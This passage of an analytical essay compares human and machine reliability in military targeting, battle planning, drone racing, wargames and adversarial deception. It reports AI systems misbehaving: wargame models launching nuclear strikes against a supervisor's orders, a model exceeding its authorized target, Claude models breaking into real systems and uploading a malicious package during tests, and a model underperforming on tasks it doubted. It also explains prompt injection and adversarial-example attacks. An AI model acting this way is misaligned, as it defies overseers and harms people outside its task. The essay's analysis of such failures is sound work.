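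Real programs use far more measurements, but they can fail the same way. Engineers can add a separate check that flags inputs unlike the training data, so the program refers the bus to a person. ARI does not expect current systems or their operators to catch such errors reliably.

A Modern War Institute (2026) paper compares a recognition program with a small child learning to identify cars, and notes that both pick up finer details as they see more examples. It concludes that programs can beat people at finding objects in huge amounts of data, "but not necessarily in accuracy". One likely reason is that a child also learns about snow, shadows and solid objects from other experiences, and so can recognize a snow-covered car without having seen one before.

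### What target-recognition programs have scored

In December 2021, the Air Force described a real case of confident error by an experimental program for finding missiles. The program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When it received data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Major General Daniel Simpson said in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 percent in the headline was the program's confidence, not its measured accuracy.

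Confident errors can do more damage than one would expect from a low score. The commander described earlier, for whom hitting a civilian truck is four times worse than letting a rocket truck go, strikes when the probability of a rocket truck is above 80 percent. If a program reports 90 percent, this commander will strike every time. If the program is right only 25 percent of the time, each strike does an average of $0.75 \times 4 = 3$ units of harm, while holding fire would do 0.25. With an equally inaccurate program that reported 25 percent, the commander would have held fire.

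Simpson blamed the training data. In the same article, Cummings, who has called the general problem "brittle AI", attributes such failures to too many images from one viewpoint. Makers of self-driving cars can film more streets, but an army may have many overhead images of a Russian or Chinese missile and almost none from other angles. Developers increasingly fill such gaps with artificial images generated from real ones.

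The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it doesn't show which change caused the poor performance. Simpson gave no score for human analysts. An analyst used to slanted views might also do badly with vertical ones, but would probably notice that the picture looked strange.

One public comparison with people appears in *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, a 2024 Kyiv Independent article that cites Bloomberg. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time across various kinds of imagery, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. On the ratio defined earlier, Maven's robustness to snow was 0.5, or somewhat lower if the 60 percent already included snowy pictures. Without a matching figure for soldiers in snow, the comparison shows that Maven was less accurate overall, but not whether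 it was less robust. It also omits how often soldiers and Maven mistook something else for a tank.

Maven's record in the field is more mixed. In its first combat trials, in the Middle East, the software reached about 80 percent accuracy within a week at identifying people, vehicles and types of building, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In Somalia, early versions judged each video frame separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and they flagged so many things that analysts soon stopped using them. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that after a specialist helped adjust the display, the software spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. People and the software were missing different things, so an average score would not show the value of that detection.

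Engineers can also retrain a system for unfamiliar conditions. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven was not ready for snow or tanks. American officers collected more satellite images, called the technology companies supplying them and had the algorithms retrained overnight, according to *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The new versions began to find vehicles in the long Russian column heading for Kyiv. Press reports still gave the poor score for snow two years later, although it may have come from an older test. Retraining also requires many images. *Point, click, destroy* reports that a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images, and that Russian tanks with their turrets blown off caused additional problems.

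No newer public test appears to have compared Maven with analysts on the same images, and opinions about current systems differ. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), by SCSP, a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, argues that the technology is now mature and that institutions lag behind it. It names two proven uses, detecting changes across wide areas and monitoring objects over time. Detecting changes is easier than identifying an object somewhere new, because the software can compare a place with an earlier picture of it.

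Manson is less positive about recognition on board drones, which she says "has not been successful". Developers retrained Maven algorithms on large amounts of data from the Pacific, and the algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. Part of the trouble was organizational, since algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit onto many kinds of drone. Manson reports that some officials would accept weak recognition at sea in wartime if civilian ships had time to leave a marked area and everything left inside it counted as hostile. The software would then only have to detect that something was there. This works only if civilian ships have left and American ships stay out or can be told apart from enemy ones.

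### Planning problems outside the crews' training

The best evidence that software can handle unfamiliar problems better than people comes from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control center, worked through simulated fighting with and without software that companies had built for one part of planning.

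In the first experiment, DASH-1, crews ran a combat scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software, according to ExecutiveGov. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the crews had just run a similar scenario.

The DASH-2 experiment in July 2025 involved choosing the best available weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The two officers may have timed different parts of the work.

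Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of software that matches a heat-seeking weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. The two statements are compatible, because neither officer said all the human plans would have worked. A mistake like this is easy to overlook in a plan that otherwise seems sensible.

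In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Ohlund said one company's AI tool gave valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At least two-thirds of the tool's errors therefore had one cause, a small-scale example of common-cause failure. Correcting such a fault helps only if engineers find it before the fighting starts.

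Generating many plans is also of limited value. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, a battle manager would have 210 valid options and 90 invalid ones, far too many to check. The plans' usefulness would then depend on how often the option at the top of the list is valid, which the validity rate for the whole list doesn't measure.

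In DASH-3, held in the fall of 2025, battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain had to propose complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, investigating a strange electronic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship. They took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their proposals were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's proposals met that standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

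Ohlund explained much of the difference in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately took crews outside their normal training and put them under pressure. Most participants knew air operations but had to combine air, sea, space, cyber and electronic weapons. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets showing each missile's and jammer's chances of defeating each target. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered the figures when they had to decide quickly, while the computer did not forget them.

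This is the strongest public evidence for Hill and Gerras's claims about memory and overload. But the human baseline of 48 percent comes from crews doing partly unfamiliar work with unfamiliar data, because the organizers had replaced the crews' usual classified networks with unclassified approximations. Trained joint planners working with their own systems might have scored much higher.

People also helped the machine reach its 97 percent. The company behind the best tool had standardized all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The problems were still new to the software, but this preparation, which the crews did not get, had removed much of the unfamiliarity from the data.

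The Air Force also compared its best tool with human performance in general. Six companies and an in-house team took part, and the Air Force appears not to have published viability scores for the other tools, the number of plans that judges scored, or the result of the best human crew. Picking the winner raises a score even when the competitors are equally good. If six tools each had a true rate of 85 percent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the standard deviation of a score would be

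$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{30}} \approx 0.065$$

and the highest of the six scores would average about 93 percent. Luck of this kind could account for part of the 97 percent, but hardly for a lead of 49 points. The unpublished scores matter more, because without them there is no way to tell whether a typical tool also beat the crews.

The organizers also left weather mostly out of the simulation, and people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The known error in DASH-2 involved cloud, so the tools had little chance to repeat it in the third experiment. Ohlund's team saw none of the made-up statements that worry Cummings. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, was more reserved than the headline figure suggests. She described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

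Proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in developing an executable plan, and Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. If software did all 13 steps correctly 97 percent of the time and nobody caught an error along the way, the whole plan would be right with probability

$$0.97^{13} \approx 0.67$$

The same calculation for people, at 48 percent, gives almost zero. Since military staffs do produce workable plans, people must be correcting earlier mistakes as they go, doing better at the other steps, or both. A test of one step can't show whether software would do the same.

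In May 2026 the Air Force linked three planning functions, using tools from different companies that passed results to one another. One captain said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one used to take, which was up to an hour. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early results again showed faster decisions and that analysis was continuing. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley said that battle managers found the tools' limitations, developers sitting behind them made changes, and the plans improved in the second week. No accuracy figures seem to have followed, so DASH-3 remains the main measurement.

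### A known course and a collision

Drone racing allows cleaner comparisons because the aircraft are alike and the winner is clear. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. The champions had a week to practice on the course, which had seven gates and a 75-meter lap. The first drone to finish three laps won.

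Swift learned mainly in simulation, but its designers also flew it on the real course and used the recordings to correct the simulator. Both sides therefore knew the course well. Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. If Swift and the champions had been evenly matched, Swift would still have won at least 15 races about one time in five, so the races alone don't prove that it was better. Its practice laps are stronger evidence, because over hundreds of laps it was faster on average and more consistent than the champions.

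Each side had some advantages in equipment. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, while expert pilots averaged 220, and it could sense its own acceleration. The pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's. Pilots could choose when to take risks and slow down when safely ahead. Swift had no information about its opponent and always flew for the fastest expected finish.

Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision, four with a gate and four with the other drone. Human pilots can keep racing after a full-speed collision if the drone still flies, but Swift's designers had not trained it to recover. Swift could also fail if the course looked different from how it had in training, such as under changed lighting, while the pilots could cope with such changes. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training Swift in more varied conditions to fix this.

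Later races were closer to how people fly. In 2025 an AI drone built by a TU Delft team beat three former champions in Abu Dhabi using a single forward-facing camera, after beating 13 other AI teams, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*.

At the same event in January 2026, the South Korean champion MinChan Kim beat an AI drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute five races to four. Kim often let the drone lead in the early races, flew cleanly and waited for it to crash. In the last race, the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. "I couldn't even breathe," Kim said afterward, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. He was obviously under stress, but he knew the course by heart and still flew well enough to win.

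Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said Kim won because he could recover and the drone could not. She said unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the drone's camera, and air disturbed by another drone could disrupt its sensors. Her team had trained it for disturbances but sometimes discovered a problem only after a flight. An earlier race that day between four AI drones showed how much the presence of other drones mattered. Two clipped gates almost immediately, one flew off course and only one finished cleanly.

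A race on a fixed course has no civilians or hidden targets, so it is better evidence of how well machines steer a drone than of how well they choose what to attack. Machines were as fast as the best pilots or faster on a familiar lap, but they usually lost once a collision had put them in a position their training did not cover. An overall score combines the two situations and so obscures this difference.

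### New facts and new tasks

Machines did well on unfamiliar problems in DASH-3 but badly in the target-recognition tests because the two differed in what was unfamiliar. A planning tool works from a list of factors, such as range, fuel and each weapon's chance of success, and its procedure can stay the same when their values change.

Suppose the list gives an infrared missile an 80 percent chance of destroying a target and a radar-guided missile 60 percent, so the tool recommends the infrared one. If a new briefing lowers the infrared missile's chance to 50 percent, the task is the same and only a fact has changed. The tool immediately switches to the radar-guided missile, whereas a tired planner may still remember the old figure.

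Now suppose the figures are still 80 and 60 percent, but cloud cuts the infrared missile's real chance of success to 10 percent. If the list has no entry for weather, the tool's procedure can't account for the cloud, so it still recommends the infrared missile. A planner who knows that cloud blocks infrared would choose the other one, even without having seen the list before.

Image recognition has no such list of facts. The program learns from examples which features of a picture matter, so snow or a new camera angle can undermine the procedure as well as change the input. The evidence so far suggests this pattern:

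| What is new | Example | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of known factors | Weapon data in DASH-3 | Little trouble for the best tool, after its developers prepared the data | Forgot or misremembered figures under pressure |
| Appearance of known objects | Snow, jungle, a new sensor | Large drops in accuracy | Racing pilots coped with new lighting; no matching scores for targeting |
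| A factor the procedure leaves out | Cloud in DASH-2 | Plausible plans that would not work | Depends on whether their training covered it |
| An event outside the practiced routine | Hitting a gate | Usually lost the race | Could often recover and continue |

People also overlook options. In DASH-2, a battle manager who needed to investigate something automatically thought of a reconnaissance plane, although a satellite might have collected the information without risking an aircraft. Software that listed every available option helped him consider weapons and sensors from other services. A wide choice of unfamiliar equipment can therefore impair people's performance more than machines', even when the goal is clear.

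A new kind of task changes the goal or the form of the answer. Software built to match weapons to targets might have to decide whether a crowd around a damaged ship is a rescue party, and what to do if it is. New missile data would not help it make that decision. A person might do better by drawing on experience from outside the job, but could also be badly wrong, as Ramos was about his own troops' target. DASH-3 did not test this kind of novelty, because everyone knew in advance what the commander wanted to achieve and that the answer should be a course of action.

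How well machines handle the unfamiliar also depends on how much time there is to adapt. In Ukraine, Maven's engineers needed new images and a night of retraining before the software could handle an unfamiliar battlefield, while a racing pilot adjusts to a collision in a fraction of a second. Machines can catch up if an army has a day between missions, but when the surprise comes during an attack, they are limited to the capabilities their designers have already given them.

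The Air Force is moving toward harder problems. In July 2026 it ran another DASH experiment, in which the rules for using force changed during the fighting. Ohlund said coming experiments would present "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect answer, according to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Those problems would come closer to testing what Cummings calls expertise. They will also be harder to score, because judges who can check whether a missile works through cloud may disagree about which of two imperfect plans is better.

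## Whether general-purpose models change the comparison

A planning tool that doesn't account for weather will recommend an infrared missile on a cloudy day, even though clouds can block the missile's sensor. A general-purpose model is less likely to make that mistake, because it has learned about clouds and infrared sensors from ordinary text, along with much else that nobody would think to list for a planning task. Much of the case against machines is based on narrower programs, such as image classifiers trained on one set of pictures, or on models of the GPT-4 generation, which dates from 2023. Models have become far more capable since then, but their reliability has improved more slowly.

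### Error rates from an earlier generation

Cummings supported her proposed ban with published error rates for GPT-4. Without much human help, it planned successfully in only about 12 percent of attempts, and in one route-planning test it succeeded 10.3 percent of the time. In scientific writing, it made things up at a rate of 28.6 percent. She sensibly chose GPT-4 because it was the newest model whose reasoning many published papers had examined, but it was more than two years old when her paper appeared in 2025.

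Those numbers are now out of date. Cummings also wrote that generative AI struggles with mathematics, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, tracks progress by a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours in November, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Cummings cited different tests, so the figures can't be compared directly. But a 12 percent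 success rate in planning no longer describes what leading models can do.

The fabrication rates Cummings cited are harder to update because they depend so much on the task. She also cited 58 percent for GPT-4 in legal analysis and 33 to 79 percent for OpenAI models that were new in 2025. No comparable rate for today's models doing military staff work appears to be public.

Current models also perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finished 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in one area. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempt, and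 they preferred their own output to better human work. A model asked to choose between its own plan and a staff officer's might therefore choose its own even when the officer's was better.

General-purpose models do worst on the tasks that depend most on judgment. In its November tests, METR had models design new ways to evaluate AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, since METR now rates the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with clearly below it a year earlier.

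The gap probably exists because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a computer can check them. A computer can easily check whether a missile has the range to reach a target, but it may be unclear for years whether a raid was worth carrying out, and people can disagree even then.

### Why succeeding half the time is not enough

To find a time horizon, METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. If $h$ is the 50 percent horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is:

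$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent. The curve through those two points has a slope $\beta$ of about 0.81 and gives the task length for any other success rate. The last column assumes the same slope for a model with a 27-hour horizon, though a newer model's curve may be steeper or flatter.

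| Success rate | GPT-5 | Model with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 25 minutes | About 5 hours |
| 99 percent | About 30 seconds | About 6 minutes |

The bottom row is only a rough illustration. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The curve is also too simple. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the headline horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although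 the doubling time would barely change.

Time horizons are much shorter in messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on benchmarks. His figures imply that, at 80 percent success, OpenAI's agents handle real research tasks of about 12 minutes and Google's handle tasks of about 9 minutes. Both are less than 1 percent of the length he extrapolated from benchmark scores. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

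A programmer can tolerate a 50 percent success rate by rerunning the model, but reruns help less than that rate suggests. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had even chances on the mixed third, five attempts would produce at least one success on only about 66 percent of tasks, compared with 97 percent if every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance. Someone would also have to recognize which attempt was right. METR's tasks are scored automatically, but a targeting officer has no answer key to check against and can't undo a missile strike.

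Industries that certify dangerous machines use very different reliability targets, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. No army holds its soldiers to that standard, and a fair one for a military model would start from how often trained people fail at the same task. Time horizons don't provide this baseline, because METR uses human completion times, mostly from successful attempts, to measure a task's difficulty. A 50 percent horizon therefore doesn't mean that people would have done better than the model. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimization tasks.

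### What makes an agent reliable

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and running programs. Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's reliability into four parts and measured each part in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on 165 general research and office tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data and made the agents' tools fail 20 percent of the time.

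| Part | What a reliable agent does | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result on repeated runs | Low in all models; smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better |
| Robustness | Performs as well after harmless changes | Near the maximum for tool failures and new formats; varied widely for reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Gives warning of likely failure | Stated confidence closer to the true success rate; uneven progress in telling successes from failures |
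| Bounded harm | Breaks rules rarely, and only in minor ways | Far fewer violations in the newest models; most were of low or moderate severity |

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately in customer service, where tasks follow a set structure, and hardly at all in the more open-ended work.

The consistency result weakens the claim that every copy of a machine performs identically. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it, and results still varied between runs. Tiny rounding differences can change an answer, and they depend partly on how many other requests the server is handling. Two headquarters could give the same model the same briefing, and one could receive a workable plan while the other received an unworkable one. Experts' judgments vary too, as Hill and Gerras noted, but Rabanser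 and colleagues did not test people, so it isn't clear whether models or experts vary more.

Rewording matters because officers phrase the same order differently. One might write "keep the enemy off the bridge" and another "deny the bridge to the enemy". A staff officer would read both the same way, but a model sensitive to wording might produce a good plan for one and a bad plan for the other.

The problem can grow when agents work together, because each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that variation measured on a single answer behaves differently along a chain of steps. Militaries are already building such chains. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and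 present commanders with options.

A model's predictability depends on both calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence is accurate on average, as when its plans work 80 percent of the time and it assigns 80 percent confidence to each. But a commander with ten such plans still can't tell which ones are likely to fail. That requires discrimination, which means assigning lower confidence to the bad plans than to the good ones. In the open-ended tasks, some of the most recent models were worse at discrimination than older ones.

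To score bounded harm, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the chance of a violation by its average severity:

$$S_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1 percent. In customer service, a minor violation might be a small overcharge and a severe one the exposure of private data. In targeting, they might be a late report and an attack on a hospital. Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues keep this score out of their overall figure and treat it as a limit that an agent must not cross.

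This part of reliability may also improve fastest with deliberate effort. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed the limits they had been given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so their results don't cover Sol or Astra.

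How much reliability an agent needs also depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. By that reasoning, Anthropic can, without contradiction, sell models for military planning while refusing to let them control autonomous weapons. That reasoning holds only if the officer reading the plans has the time and knowledge to reject the bad ones.

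### Wargames against human experts

Wargames let researchers compare models with people on decisions that have no established correct answer. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then gave the same scenario to models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, which chose a team's actions either directly or after simulating a discussion among its members.

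The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Their aggressiveness varied with the model, the instructions and whether the model had simulated a discussion first. In the simulated discussions, players agreed far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. A staff that used such a model to play the enemy would have learned little about how a particular opponent might behave.

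A model that disagrees with experts may still be right, though. Hill and Blair expect AI to devise strategies that commanders can't understand, and they would say that a superior strategist ought to disagree with experts sometimes. A wargame shows how a model's choices differ from people's, but nobody can check which choices would have ended a real crisis better.

Later studies have mostly tested models without human players. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders. All five escalated early in the game, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not remove the risk, and some models launched nuclear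 strikes against a supervisor's orders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of his 21 games.

These results are a good reason not to give such models authority over nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence that machines are more aggressive than people, because a human team given the same rules and list of actions might also have escalated. Both people and models may also take risks in a game that they would avoid in a real crisis.

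### Faults that older machines did not have

General-purpose models can write convincing reports about things that don't exist, an error that image classifiers can't make. The false report about a Chinese ship's cargo during the war with Iran shows how far such an error can spread. Giving a model the relevant documents reduces the problem but doesn't reliably eliminate it. Cummings cites a news-summary experiment in which a model with access to retrieved documents still fabricated material at a rate of 27.6 percent. That system is now old. The Air Force's DASH organizers saw no invented statements from their tools, but they had given the tools a short, prepared briefing, whereas a wartime headquarters would have thousands of documents that contradict one another.

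A general-purpose model can also follow instructions hidden in the material it is reading, which engineers call prompt injection. Its orders and its evidence both arrive as text, and it may not keep them apart. For example, a captured message might contain a line telling any AI system to mark certain coordinates as a hospital. A human translator would report that line as suspicious, but a model might carry it out. Rabanser and colleagues list prompt injection as a known weakness but left deliberate attacks out of their study, so their scores describe reliability only when nobody is trying to fool the agent.

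Models can also misjudge whether a situation is real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

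The testers made the first mistake in these cases by giving the models false information and an open connection. A human hacker who believed the same briefing might have done the same damage. But the models had evidence that the briefing was wrong and gave that evidence too little weight, much as the sailor on the *Vincennes* kept reporting a descent while his screen showed the airliner climbing. Richard and colleagues see the testing failures that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 as signs that the field still lacks proper engineering standards.

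Military forces are especially exposed to this error because they spend most of their time on exercises, often with the same equipment and software they would use in war. A model may treat the people at a real target as simulated because it mistakes the strike for an exercise, or recommend retaliation because it mistakes an exercise for a real attack. Soldiers on an exercise have many clues beyond their orders, such as blank ammunition, umpires and having slept at home the night before. A model has only its instructions and data feeds, and an enemy who gained access to those could try to make it mistake a real attack for a drill.

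AI models may also show something like human reluctance, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models performed worse on tasks it had ethical doubts about.

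## Deception of machines and of people

Chance conditions such as snow or a new camera angle can make a machine fail. In war, an enemy also looks for conditions that will make the machine fail and creates them. Armies have always tried to deceive human opponents too, so a fair comparison requires measuring how easily an enemy can deceive people and machines, and how quickly each recovers.

### When the enemy chooses the conditions

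In the earlier hypothetical comparison, the machine succeeds in 95 percent of familiar cases and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones, and the person in 85 and 70 percent. An opponent who can always force the worst condition makes the mix of cases irrelevant. Only the lowest success rate counts:

$$S_{\text{worst}} = \min_i s_i$$

The machine's value is then 50 percent and the person's is 70 percent, whatever their averages were.

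Real enemies have only partial control. Suppose the enemy can impose unfamiliar conditions on a share $q$ of all cases, and one in ten of the rest is unfamiliar anyway. The total share of unfamiliar cases is:

$$u = q + 0.1(1-q)$$

The machine loses its lead when $u$ reaches one-third, which happens when $q$ is about 26 percent, meaning that the enemy can spoil roughly one case in four.

Both worst-case figures are probably too high, because each is an average over many situations. If the enemy discovers that a machine always fails over snow, as in the earlier example, and can lure it there every time, its success rate falls to zero. A machine that fails at random would still succeed half the time. People also have weak spots that their 70 percent average doesn't show, and these may differ from the machine's. For example, a plywood truck might fool the machine, while a false radio message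 might fool the person, so each needs testing against the tricks that work best on it.

Armies can't know all those tricks in advance. Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even when systems work well in testing, "we don't know what the enemy is going to do."

### Small changes that mislead a program

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a learned system misreads it, often in a way that would not fool a person. Engineers adjust the program to reduce its errors, whereas an attacker leaves it alone and adjusts the picture to increase them:

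$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \text{error}\bigl(f(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)$$

As before, $f$ is the program, $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the attacker's change. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person would hardly notice it.

A tiny change can have a large effect because the attacker can spread it over the whole picture. Consider a toy program that multiplies the brightness of each of 100,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. If the attacker changes every pixel by 1 percent of full brightness, always in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by:

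$$100{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 1$$

Random noise of the same strength as the attack mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by only about 0.003. If a drop of 1 is enough to turn "tank" into "car", the attack works, but noise from a poor camera would make no difference. A program can therefore do well in tests with poor images and still be easy to attack. Image classifiers that match or beat people in some settings still have this weakness, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

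Printed patterns work less well outdoors than the same patterns on a screen. On a screen, the attacker sets every pixel exactly. A printed panel covers only part of the scene, and sunlight, dust and the printer alter its colors. From a distance, the camera blurs neighboring details, which removes the fine differences that the attack depends on. The panel's apparent size and angle also change as a drone approaches. A pattern that works under all these conditions usually needs to be large and bold, so a person is more likely to notice it.

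The attacker also needs to know something about the program. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their drones' software, which makes it hard for Russia to reverse engineer a captured drone. Encryption should also make attacks harder to rehearse. But these developers often build on open-source vision models, which Russian engineers can download too. An attack designed for one model sometimes works on a related one.

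### Marines under a cardboard box

An enemy can deceive a program without using mathematics if the program has learned to recognize its target in too few forms. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a DARPA test of a system for detecting people approaching a squad. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected.

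All eight Marines avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two hid under a cardboard box, and observers could hear them giggling. Another walked holding a small fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to recognize walking people, and none of these Marines looked like one. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre that people are harder to recognize than tanks because a person's appearance changes more with walking, standing or carrying a weapon than a tank's does with movement.

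Eight attempts is a small sample, and some of the Marines worked in pairs. But a detector that caught 30 percent of such approaches would miss eight independent ones in a row only about 6 percent of the time, so this detector was probably very poor at the task. The Marines had also supplied the training data and knew what was in it, an advantage most enemies lack. No human sentry took the same test, but one would be very unlikely to ignore a box with giggling coming from inside it.

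Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. He expects the underlying problem to last, because people will keep inventing new tricks. Engineers could add boxes and trees to the training data, but the next squad would try something else. Engineers could also have the system report anything that moves, but then stray dogs would cause false alarms.

### A Go program with a blind spot

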